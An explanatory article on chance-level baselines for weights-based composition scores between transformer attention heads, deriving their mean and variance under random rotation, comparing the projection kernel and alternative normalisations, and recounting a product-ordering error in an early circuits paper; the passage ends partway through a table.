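# Random baselines for composition scores between attention heads

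## What a composition score measures and why it needs a baseline

A composition score is a number that estimates, from a transformer language model's weights, how strongly one attention head's output feeds a later head. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and attention heads are the parts that move information from one position in a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, want to know which heads work together. They can investigate this by running the model on many texts and interfering with it, but they can compute a composition score without any text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score.

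Even two matrices of random numbers get a composition score above zero. A raw score of 0.05 therefore means very little until we know what two unconnected heads would score.

The method is still in use. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small transformers and asked which heads copy earlier text, without suggesting a method. Among other analyses, Claude computed composition scores and compared them with scores from random matrices. All 15 of its answers included the head that Kundu had identified by running the networks, though for two of the three networks it usually named extra heads.

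### The residual stream and the parts of a head

A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. The vector's length is the width, d, which is 768 in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Heads are said to "read" from the residual stream and "write" to it, and both words mean multiplication by a matrix.

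GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The residual stream has d = 768 dimensions, and each head has a head dimension of m = 64. The query, key and value matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are m × d, and each turns a vector of length 768 into one of length 64. The output matrix, $W_O$, is d × m and turns a vector of length 64 back into one of length 768.

At every position the head computes a query and a key. For each query, a softmax turns its dot products with the keys into proportions, which set how much the query's position attends to each key's position. The head then averages the value vectors using those proportions as weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position.

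Queries and keys affect the result only through their dot product, and values only through the output matrix. So Elhage and colleagues merged the four matrices into two:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Both are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each maps through the head's 64 dimensions. An OV matrix therefore responds only to a 64-dimensional subspace of its input and writes only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

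### Three ways for one head to feed another

If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each name is one token, a model can use two heads to predict that "Lovelace" comes next. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. At "Lovelace", it copies information about "Ada" into the residual stream. The second, an induction head in a later layer, computes a key at "Lovelace" that includes this information. The query at the second "Ada" matches that key, so the induction head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it as the prediction.

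This is key composition, in which the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. In query composition, the earlier head's output instead changes the later head's query at the position that does the attending. The previous-token head also writes the preceding word at the second "Ada", and if the induction head's query used that information, the match would depend on two words of context instead of one. In value composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of what the later head copies. The induction head would then copy the trace of "Ada" stored at "Lovelace" along with "Lovelace" itself. Unlike key and query composition, value composition doesn't change where the later head attends. It chains two copying steps, so the pair behaves like one additional head.

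All three kinds of composition occur in GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied one case of each, including a head in layer 3 that feeds the values of a head in layer 7, which feeds the queries of a head in layer 9. Induction heads compose mainly through their keys, as the theory predicts. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the upstream heads that compose with a given head. On the key side of induction heads, it found a previous-token head in 98% of cases, at a median rank of 3, and a duplicate-token head in only 10%.

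The matrices that belong in the score follow from the attention computation, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, set out in full. Let X hold the residual stream vectors as columns, one per position, before the earlier head (head 1) acts, and let A be that head's attention pattern. Head 1 adds $O = W_{OV}^{(1)} X A^\top$. The later head (head 2) then computes its attention from

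$$(X+O)^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} (X+O) = X^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} X + O^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} X + X^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} O + O^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} O.$$

Head 1's output appears on the query side in the second term and on the key side in the third. Substituting for O in the third term gives $X^\top \big(W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\big) X A^\top$, so the product in brackets is the link from head 1 to the keys of head 2, as far as the weights determine it. The second term gives $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ for queries in the same way, and the value path gives $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$. (The last term, with head 1 on both sides, has no score of its own.)

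### The score and its range

Elhage and colleagues measured the size of each product and divided by the sizes of its two factors:

$$\text{query: } \frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F} \qquad \text{key: } \frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F} \qquad \text{value: } \frac{\|W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^{(2)}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}$$

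Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The division removes overall scale, so doubling every entry of one matrix leaves the score unchanged. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which the first head is in an earlier layer than the second, and each pair has three scores, for a total of 28,512.

The singular value decomposition shows what these ratios respond to. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value:

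$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad M = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma'_i\, u'_i v_i'^\top,$$

where M stands for whichever matrix of head 2 the score uses. The input directions of a matrix are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are its output directions. When M multiplies $W_{OV}^{(1)}$, the two heads meet only in the dot products $v'_i \cdot u_j$, each the cosine of the angle between a direction that head 2 reads and a direction that head 1 writes. Writing S for the score,

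$$S^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p'_i\, p_j\, (v'_i \cdot u_j)^2, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \quad p'_i = \frac{\sigma_i'^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k'^2}.$$

The weights $p'_i p_j$ add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines (4,096 of them in GPT-2 small). Each squared cosine lies between 0 and 1, so the score does too.

A score of zero means that every direction head 1 writes is perpendicular to every direction head 2 reads. A score of one requires every cosine that carries weight to be 1 or −1. A single vector cannot line up with two perpendicular ones, so both matrices would have to act along only one direction. A small score does not imply a weak connection. If two heads use all 64 of their dimensions equally and head 2 reads exactly the subspace that head 1 writes, the squared cosines add up to 64, each with weight 1/4,096, and the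 score is $\sqrt{1/64} = 0.125$.

The score depends heavily on the heads' singular values. Suppose two heads have two directions each, one carrying 90% of the weight and the other 10%, and head 2 reads exactly the plane that head 1 writes. If head 2's strong direction aligns with head 1's strong direction, and weak with weak, the squared score is 0.81 + 0.01 and the score is 0.91. If each strong direction aligns with the other head's weak one, the squared score is 0.09 + 0.09 and the score is 0.42, even though the planes still overlap completely. Yamagiwa and colleagues count this as a limitation, because a few dominant directions can outweigh the overlap of all the others. One could equally see it as the purpose of the score, since a head transmits more along its strong directions. Which view is right depends on whether the information that matters travels along those directions, and that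 cannot be determined from the weights alone.

Squaring also discards the sign, so a later head that attends towards whatever the earlier head marked gets the same score as one that attends away from it. Elhage and colleagues had to check the sign separately for their induction heads, using eigenvalues, and found that the key-composition term strongly favoured matches between identical tokens.

### Why unrelated heads score above zero

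The squared cosines between a unit vector in d dimensions and any complete set of d perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared cosine has the same average, 1/d. Random directions in a wide residual stream are therefore nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. With d = 768, a typical cosine is about 0.036, an angle of roughly 88 degrees.

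The squared score averages thousands of these squared cosines. None of them is negative, so they can't cancel, and averaging over more directions makes the result less variable without pulling it towards zero. For two heads the size of those in GPT-2 small, chance alone gives a score of about 0.036, more than a quarter of the 0.125 that complete and even overlap would give.

Other measures of overlap also give random heads a score above zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compares the subspaces that two heads read from, on a scale from 0 to 1. It derives an expected similarity of about 0.143 for random heads with d = 768 and m = 128, which matched a simulation of 1,000 random pairs.

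Zero is not a realistic baseline for the composition scores of most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Training could in principle make heads' subspaces overlap less than random ones, and Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write to completely separate subspaces because each subspace is small. But the model has 144 heads, and its 768 dimensions have room for only 12 perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions, which is enough for the heads of one layer.

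Interpreting a composition score requires a null distribution, which is the spread of scores expected if the two heads were unrelated in a stated sense. The sense must be stated because "unrelated" could mean two matrices of random numbers, two real heads turned at random relative to each other, or two real heads in the wrong order to communicate. A baseline is the value or distribution with which researchers compare an observed score. It may be a whole null distribution or just its average, which Elhage and colleagues subtracted from their scores. An edge is an ordered pair of heads, earlier to later, that a researcher judges to be connected through the query, key or value.

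The average score of unrelated pairs is not enough to decide which pairs are edges, since about half of unrelated pairs would exceed it. A cut-off must also account for the spread of their scores and the number of comparisons. With 28,512 scores, a cut-off that unrelated pairs pass 1% of the time would admit about 285 edges even if no heads were connected. Selecting the highest-ranked scores avoids choosing a cut-off, but it also returns edges whether or not any heads are connected. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew "wiring diagrams" of GPT-2 small from the 20 highest scores of each kind, and the same procedure would return 20 edges of each kind from an untrained network.

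One natural comparison is with the start of training, when the weights are random. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked key-composition scores between first-layer and second-layer heads over training, including the heads that became previous-token and induction heads. Such scores should begin near chance, so a reader can see a connection form as training proceeds.

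Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads. Subtracting the same baseline from every score cannot fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A baseline can change the ranking only if it differs from one pair to another.

### What a weights-only score leaves out

The formulas describe a direct path from one head to another through an otherwise inactive network. Real models put several things in the way.

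Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by one number, so it scales the contributions of all earlier heads equally at a given reading. But that number varies between positions and layers, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Folding in the gains stretches some coordinates more than others, which changes the directions a head reads. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that standard preprocessing of the weights substantially changes composition scores while leaving the model's output unchanged, so two people can get different scores from the same model.

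MLP layers, the blocks of artificial neurons that alternate with attention, are a larger omission. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A head may feed an MLP layer that feeds a later head, and the product of the two heads' matrices does not capture that route. The score can also overstate composition, because a layer in between may cancel what the first head wrote before the second head reads it. Elhage and colleagues developed the score on small models without MLP layers, where the first problem does not arise.

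The score also leaves out the attention patterns, so a pair can score highly even if the later head rarely attends to the positions where the earlier head writes anything useful.

Finally, the score treats all input directions as equally common. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the average squared length of its output when the inputs vary equally in every direction, but activations in trained transformers do not vary equally. Attention outputs lie mostly in part of the space. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that 39.1% of the dimensions of attention outputs were enough to recover over 99% of the performance lost when the outputs were removed, compared with 96.9% for the residual stream. The paper suggests that the subspaces of different heads overlap. If so, uniformly random directions may be a poor model of where real heads write.

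Bushnaq and colleagues responded to the same concern by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. They had to recompute the baseline with the same weighting, because even unrelated matrices overlap more when the activations vary along only a few directions. No formula was available, so they used simulation.

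## What theory says two unrelated heads will score

Two heads are unrelated in the simplest sense when the directions one head writes have nothing to do with the directions the other reads. The isotropic null models this for any two heads by holding head 2 fixed and turning all of head 1's output directions together by a random rotation of the d-dimensional space, with every rotation equally likely. The directions stay perpendicular to one another and keep their strengths, but as a group they can point anywhere. The scores from all possible rotations form the null distribution.

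The mean and variance of the squared score under this null have exact formulas, so estimating them doesn't require simulation. The full distribution is harder to obtain.

### The average squared score is 1/d

Each cosine in the formula for the squared score now compares a fixed direction with a random one, so its square averages 1/d. The weights $p'_i p_j$ add up to one, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p'_i\, p_j \cdot \frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{d}.$$

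The squared cosines depend on one another because a single rotation moves all of head 1's directions at once. That doesn't affect the result, since the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. The result doesn't depend on the singular values or the head dimension. Query, key and value scores all have the same average.

$\sqrt{d}\,S$ is the root-mean-square size of head 2's response to head 1's output, divided by the root-mean-square size of its response to noise that has the same total strength as that output but is equally strong in every direction. At chance, this ratio is about one.

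The typical score is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The table gives it for four widths, including those of GPT-2 small and BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that Yamagiwa and colleagues also analysed. The last column uses the raw score of 0.05 from the start of the previous section.

| Width d | Mean squared score, 1/d | Typical score, 1/√d | 0.05 as a multiple of the typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
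| 512 | 0.00195 | 0.044 | 1.13 |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.00130 | 0.036 | 1.39 |
| 1,024 (BLOOM-560M) | 0.00098 | 0.031 | 1.60 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 3.20 |

A score that is barely above chance in a narrow model can be several times chance in a wide one, so raw scores from models of different widths are not comparable.

$1/\sqrt{d}$ is the root mean square of the score, and the mean is slightly lower. The gap is negligible for most pairs of heads and largest when each head acts along a single direction. The score is then the absolute cosine between two random vectors, which in GPT-2 small has a mean of about 0.029 and a root mean square of 0.036.

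### Head dimension sets the ceiling

A model with d = 768 has the same average chance score whether its heads have 32 dimensions or 128. The highest possible score does depend on head dimension. For given singular values, the score is highest when head 1's strongest output direction coincides with head 2's strongest input direction, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. With both lists of weights in descending order,

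$$S_{\max}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p'_i\, p_i.$$

If both spectra are flat, meaning that all m singular values of each matrix are equal, every weight is 1/m and the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{m}$. For m = 64, this is the 0.125 from the previous section. The ceiling would be 0.177 for m = 32 and 0.088 for m = 128, while chance would stay at 0.036.

For flat spectra, the chance score is a fraction $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the ceiling. In many transformers, including GPT-2 small, m is d divided by the number of heads in a layer, so this fraction is one over the square root of the number of heads. It is 0.29 for the 12 heads of GPT-2 small and 0.25 for the 16 of BLOOM-560M. With fewer, larger heads, the chance score is closer to the ceiling. If one head has m = d and a flat spectrum, the score is $1/\sqrt{d}$ however the other head is oriented, so it carries no information about the connection.

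Real spectra are not flat, so the number of dimensions a head nominally has can overstate the number it uses. The effective rank corrects for this:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^4} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

The effective rank equals m when all m singular values are equal and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. The two-direction heads from the previous section, with weights of 90% and 10%, have an effective rank of 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

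When two heads have the same spectrum, the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the effective rank of each head's matrix. For the two-direction heads that gives 0.91, the score they had when their strong directions were aligned. An effective rank of 10 gives a ceiling of 0.32. If the spectra differ, the ceiling can't exceed $(r_1 r_2)^{-1/4}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two effective ranks.

Effective rank also has a definition based on entropy. Yamagiwa and colleagues apply it to the query, key, value and output matrices of GPT-2 small separately, and report values that average fairly close to 64. The two definitions can give very different values. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, the entropy-based effective rank is about 53, because most of the singular values are equal. The effective rank defined above is about 2.6, because squaring gives the large singular value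 61% of the weight. The definition above is the relevant one here because composition scores depend on squared singular values. A mean close to 64 under the entropy-based definition therefore does not show that the QK and OV matrices have nearly flat spectra.

Some evidence suggests that a few directions dominate high scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five highest-scoring pairs of each kind in GPT-2 small and sorted the 4,096 terms that make up each squared score. The largest 10 to 100 terms typically supplied most of the total.

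### How far chance scores spread

Whether a score of 0.040 is unusual depends on the variance, which is where the effective ranks come in:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\frac{1}{r_1}-\frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\frac{1}{r_2}-\frac{1}{d}\right).$$

The derivation starts from the squared cosine between one fixed and one random direction. Its variance is

$$V = \frac{2(d-1)}{d^2(d+2)},$$

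so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times its mean. Single squared cosines are very erratic, and only averaging makes the score stable.

How much averaging helps depends on how the squared cosines vary together. Yamagiwa and colleagues give the covariances, which they obtain from a formula in a textbook on random matrices by Elizabeth Meckes. Dividing them by V turns them into correlations:

- Two squared cosines that share one direction have a correlation of $-1/(d-1)$. A direction's squared cosines with a complete set of axes must add up to one, so when one is large the others tend to be small.
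- Two that share neither direction have a correlation of $1/(d-1)^2$, which is almost zero.

Yamagiwa and colleagues combine these covariances with equal weights. Extending the calculation to unequal weights is a further step, derived here from their results. It is short because the correlations factorise. Let $c_{jk}$ be 1 when j = k and $-1/(d-1)$ otherwise. The correlation between the squared cosine for the pair (i, j) and the one for the pair (l, k) is then $c_{il}\,c_{jk}$, and the variance splits into a factor for each head:

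$$\operatorname{Var}(S^2) = V\left(\sum_{j,k} p_j\, p_k\, c_{jk}\right)\left(\sum_{i,l} p'_i\, p'_l\, c_{il}\right).$$

In the first factor, the terms with j = k add up to $1/r_1$. The other weights add up to $1 - 1/r_1$, and each carries a factor of $-1/(d-1)$. So

$$\sum_{j,k} p_j\, p_k\, c_{jk} = \frac{1}{r_1} - \frac{1-1/r_1}{d-1} = \frac{d}{d-1}\left(\frac{1}{r_1}-\frac{1}{d}\right).$$

The second factor has the same form with $r_2$, and multiplying both by V gives the formula.

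A second route leads to the same place. Guo (2026), in *Conditional Gaussian Limits and Character Laws for Randomized Symmetric-Group Representations*, proves the mean and variance of $\operatorname{Tr}(AOBO^\top)$ for any two fixed d × d matrices A and B and a random rotation O. (The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and O may also include a reflection.) The paper concerns random permutations and has nothing to do with neural networks, and Guo presents these identities as standard. For symmetric matrices they reduce to

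$$\mathbb{E} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}A\,\operatorname{Tr}B}{d}, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\|A\|_F^2-\frac{(\operatorname{Tr}A)^2}{d}\right)\left(\|B\|_F^2-\frac{(\operatorname{Tr}B)^2}{d}\right).$$

To apply them to heads, set

$$A = \frac{M^\top M}{\|M\|_F^2}, \qquad B = \frac{W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{OV}^{(1)\top}}{\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F^2}.$$

The trace is then the squared score after the rotation. Both matrices have a trace of one, and their squared Frobenius norms are $1/r_2$ and $1/r_1$. Substituting these values gives a mean of $1/d$ and the variance above. The identities are Guo's, and the substitution is again derived here.

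The formula gives the expected variance at both extremes. If each head acts along a single direction, both effective ranks are 1 and the variance is V, the variance of a single squared cosine. If either matrix acts equally along all d directions, its effective rank is d and the variance is zero, which fits the earlier observation that such a head always scores $1/\sqrt{d}$.

When the effective ranks are much smaller than d, the standard deviation of the squared score is roughly $\sqrt{2/(r_1 r_2)}$ times its mean. The product $r_1 r_2$ acts like the number of independent squared cosines in the average. The table shows exact values for two heads with the same spectrum at GPT-2 small's width.

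| Effective rank of both heads | Standard deviation of the squared score, relative to its mean | Highest possible score | Standard deviations by which a score of 0.040 exceeds chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 11.3 |
| 32 | 4.2% | 0.177 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.316 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 141% | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column gives distances on the scale of the squared score. When the relative spread is small, the score itself has about half the relative spread of its square. Chance scores are therefore about 0.0361 ± 0.0004 for heads with an effective rank of 64, and 0.036 ± 0.0025 for heads with an effective rank of 10.

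A score of 0.040 would be highly unusual for the first kind of pair but ordinary for the second. Under the isotropic null, all pairs in a model have the same average score, but the spread differs from pair to pair, so dividing scores by the spread can change how the pairs rank. Heads with a few dominant directions are more likely to score high by chance, so they need a higher score to count as unusual under this null.

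The mean and variance do not determine the tails of the distribution, which matter when a researcher compares thousands of pairs. With flat spectra and m = 64, the squared score is an average of 4,096 weakly dependent terms, so a normal distribution should be a good approximation. With low effective ranks, the distribution is lopsided because the squared score can't fall below zero but can rise far above its mean. In the extreme case, where each head acts along one direction, a score of three times $1/\sqrt{d}$ or more occurs in about 0.3% of rotations. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the squared score would give a probability below one in a hundred million. For pairs with low effective ranks, it is safer to simulate the rotations and count how many give a score that high.

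### The projection kernel is the score without the singular values

Some researchers would rather measure how much two heads' subspaces overlap, whatever the strength of each direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel for this purpose. It starts from the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle available among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until there are m angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

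$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v'_i\cdot u_j)^2.$$

The overlap between two m-dimensional subspaces ranges from 0, when they are perpendicular, to m, when they are identical. If both subspaces are spanned by axes of the same coordinate system, the overlap equals the number of axes they share.

The right-hand side contains the same squared cosines as the composition score but weights them equally. If both heads have flat spectra, $\mathrm{PK} = m^2 S^2$. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that, in general, the projection kernel is $m^2$ times the squared composition score of two projection matrices, each of which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in a subspace.

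The same argument as before gives the mean score for two unrelated heads. There are $m^2$ squared cosines and each averages $1/d$, so the mean is $m^2/d$. In GPT-2 small, where $m = 64$ and $d = 768$, this is 5.33 out of a possible 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this to placing red balls in $m$ of $d$ boxes at random, then blue balls in $m$ boxes chosen independently. Each box has a probability of $(m/d)^2$ of receiving both colours, so on average $m^2/d$ boxes do. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small should thus share the equivalent of about five dimensions by chance.

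For the variance, they fix one subspace along the first m coordinate axes and rotate the other at random. The projection kernel is then the sum of the squared entries in the top-left m × m corner of the rotation matrix. They first treat the entries as independent normal variables, which gives a standard deviation of 0.118 for GPT-2 small. Allowing for the dependence between entries gives the exact variance,

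$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{PK}) = \frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)},$$

and a standard deviation of 0.108.

This checks the variance formula for composition scores. When $r_1 = r_2 = m$, the projection kernel is $m^2$ times the squared score, so multiplying the formula by $m^4$ gives exactly the kernel's variance formula. The relative spread also agrees, since 0.108 is 2.0% of 5.33.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use a normal distribution with this mean and variance as their reference for unrelated heads. They did not prove that the distribution is normal, but they compared the approximation with 100,000 simulated pairs of subspaces and found a good match, better than the one that treats the entries as independent. (That is a test of the mathematics, and the projection kernels of real heads spread differently.)

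Researchers in other fields derived the same chance level separately. *Grassmannian diffusion maps based dimension reduction and classification for high-dimensional data* (2020) contains lemmas relating the expected projection kernel between random subspaces to the dimensions of the subspaces and the surrounding space. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) divides the projection kernel by the subspace dimension k, calls the result the overlap, and proves that it averages exactly k/D for random subspaces of a D-dimensional space. With k = 64 and D = 768, the average overlap is 1/12, which is the expected projection kernel, 5.33, divided by 64.

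The 2025 paper also shows that the choice of similarity measure matters in large spaces. On random subspaces, measures that depend strongly on individual angles quickly fell to zero as the space grew, while those that average over all the angles, including the overlap, settled at predictable values. The paper then used k/D as the chance level to judge whether a network's largest parameters coincide with the directions in which its loss curves most sharply. For an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, the overlap was more than a thousand times the chance level, although it could still look small in absolute terms.

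### A baseline belongs to its normalisation

The ceiling on the composition score is inconvenient, because two heads that match perfectly can score 0.125 or 0.9 depending on their spectra. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a tighter denominator that removes this difference. Instead of multiplying the two Frobenius norms, they arrange both heads' singular values in descending order, multiply them position by position, and take the root of the sum of squares:

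$$T = \frac{\|M\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i'^2\,\sigma_i^2}}.$$

This denominator is the largest value the numerator can take for the given singular values. T is therefore the original score divided by its maximum, and it equals one whenever the heads' directions match in order of strength.

The change of denominator also moves the chance level. Rotating a head leaves its singular values alone, so the ceiling is a constant for each pair and the 1/d result gives

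$$\mathbb{E}[T^2] = \frac{1}{d\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} p'_i\, p_i}.$$

For flat spectra the sum is 1/m, and the typical chance value of T is $\sqrt{m/d}$, or 0.29 in GPT-2 small. For two heads with the same spectrum and an effective rank of 10, it is $\sqrt{10/768}$, or 0.11. Across all possible spectra, the typical value ranges from 0.036, when each head has a single direction, to 0.29, when at least one of the two spectra is flat.

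So a score of 0.2 on this scale would be below chance for one pair and well above it for another. Comparing scores on this scale with 0.036, the baseline for the original score, would make almost every pair of heads in the model look strongly connected, including pairs of random matrices. The 0.143 from Bushnaq and colleagues is also unusable for either version of the composition score.

For heads with flat spectra in GPT-2 small, the measures compare as follows.

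| Measure | Typical value by chance | Value for identical subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| Score with Turner and Strand's denominator | 0.29 | 1 |
| Projection kernel | 5.33 | 64 |
| Projection kernel divided by m | 0.083 | 1 |

The comparison also depends on whether a researcher subtracts the chance level or divides by it. Suppose two pairs of heads both have an original score of 0.05, the first with flat spectra and the second with identical spectra of effective rank 10. With Turner and Strand's denominator, their scores become 0.40 and 0.16. Subtracting each pair's chance level leaves 0.11 and 0.04, so the first pair looks more than twice as strongly connected. Dividing by the chance level gives 1.39 for both pairs, as it does with the original score, because the ceiling cancels.

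The squared score is also the same number of standard deviations above chance with either denominator: about 45 for the first pair and about 6.6 for the second. So once the null distribution uses each pair's own singular values, the denominator doesn't affect how surprising a score is.

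## Simulated random matrices and the first published baseline

Elhage and colleagues estimated the chance level by averaging the scores of simulated random matrices with the same shapes as the heads' matrices. They then subtracted that average from every score in their diagram.

### One connection in a two-layer model

The diagram showed a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The models in the paper typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer, the same as GPT-2 small. A two-layer model of that size has 144 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. Each pair has three scores, which makes 432 in total.

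After the subtraction, only key composition stood out, and only from one first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads it composed with were induction heads.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that most heads in this model do not compose substantially. A head that works alone can learn only simple rules, such as predicting "mind" after "in" if "keep" appeared earlier in the text. They described the model as roughly a large collection of such rules, plus the induction heads.

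Elhage and colleagues note in the diagram's caption that most heads have "a much smaller composition than random matrices", without giving numbers. They also reported no spread or cut-off, so when they called the key composition "significant", they meant that it was large, not that they had tested it statistically.

### A product in the wrong order

The diagram was wrong. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later explained the error in a correction. The team had written a library that speeds up calculations with low-rank matrices by reordering products. For some quantities this is legitimate: AB and BA have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a program can often work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a much larger one. The library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it fails. Take

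$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here AB is zero in every entry, so its norm is 0, while BA equals A and has a norm of 1.

For key composition, the team meant to compute

$$\|W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\|_F,$$

but the library returned one of

$$\|W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top}\|_F \quad\text{or}\quad \|W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}\|_F.$$

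Query and value composition suffered from the same mistake.

In the intended product, matrices from the two heads are adjacent only where $W_K^{(2)}$ multiplies $W_O^{(1)}$, which compares what head 2's keys read with what head 1 writes. In the reordered products, $W_V^{(1)}$ also multiplies $W_Q^{(2)\top}$, which compares what head 1's values read with what head 2's queries read. A reordered product is large only if there is overlap in both comparisons.

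A previous-token head and an induction head pass both. The previous-token head copies the identity of a token, and the induction head matches its query against that identity. The mistaken quantity therefore detected induction well, and Olah notes that it filtered out other kinds of composition.

The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. Most of the difference comes from another first-layer head, which attends to several recent tokens and feeds two of the induction heads. Olah points out that this agrees with the paper's account of other models, in which induction heads often match on more than one token of context. The claim that only one first-layer head composed significantly therefore no longer holds.

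Key composition with the previous-token head remained as important as before. The paper also had evidence for it that did not come from the diagram, which was the only one the error affected. The induction heads attended to the right positions even in repeated sequences of random tokens. (When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the experiment on another two-layer model, they too found a high key-composition score between a previous-token head and an induction head.)

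A separate experiment also supported the finding that value composition matters little. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns, removed the paths that run through two heads in succession, and found that the model predicted text only slightly worse. This experiment does not cover query or key composition, which act through the attention patterns.

### The mistaken quantity has a different chance level

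Reordering the product also changes the score expected from two unrelated heads. If all four matrices have independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, each entry of a product is a sum over paths through the inner dimensions. Each path contributes a variance of 1 and different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected squared norm of the product is the product of all the dimensions along the chain, including both ends.

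The intended product runs through dimensions d, m, d, m, d, which gives $d^3m^2$. The reordered one runs through m, d, m, d, m, which gives $m^3d^2$. The denominator of the score contains two matrices with an expected squared norm of $d^2m$ each. Because these norms vary little from draw to draw, dividing the averages gives a good approximation:

$$\text{intended: } \frac{d^3m^2}{d^4m^2} = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{reordered: } \frac{m^3d^2}{d^4m^2} = \frac{m}{d^2}.$$

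The typical chance score is thus $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the intended product and $\sqrt{m}/d$ for the reordered one. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, these are 0.036 and 0.010. Heads with flat spectra and random directions give the same two values.

The next table extends the comparison to heads that do overlap, again with flat spectra, d = 768 and m = 64. "Keys match" means head 2's keys read exactly the subspace that head 1 writes. "Queries match" means head 2's queries read exactly the subspace that head 1's values read.

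| Relation between the heads | Intended score | Reordered score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither matches | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Queries match, keys unrelated | 0.036 | 0.036 |
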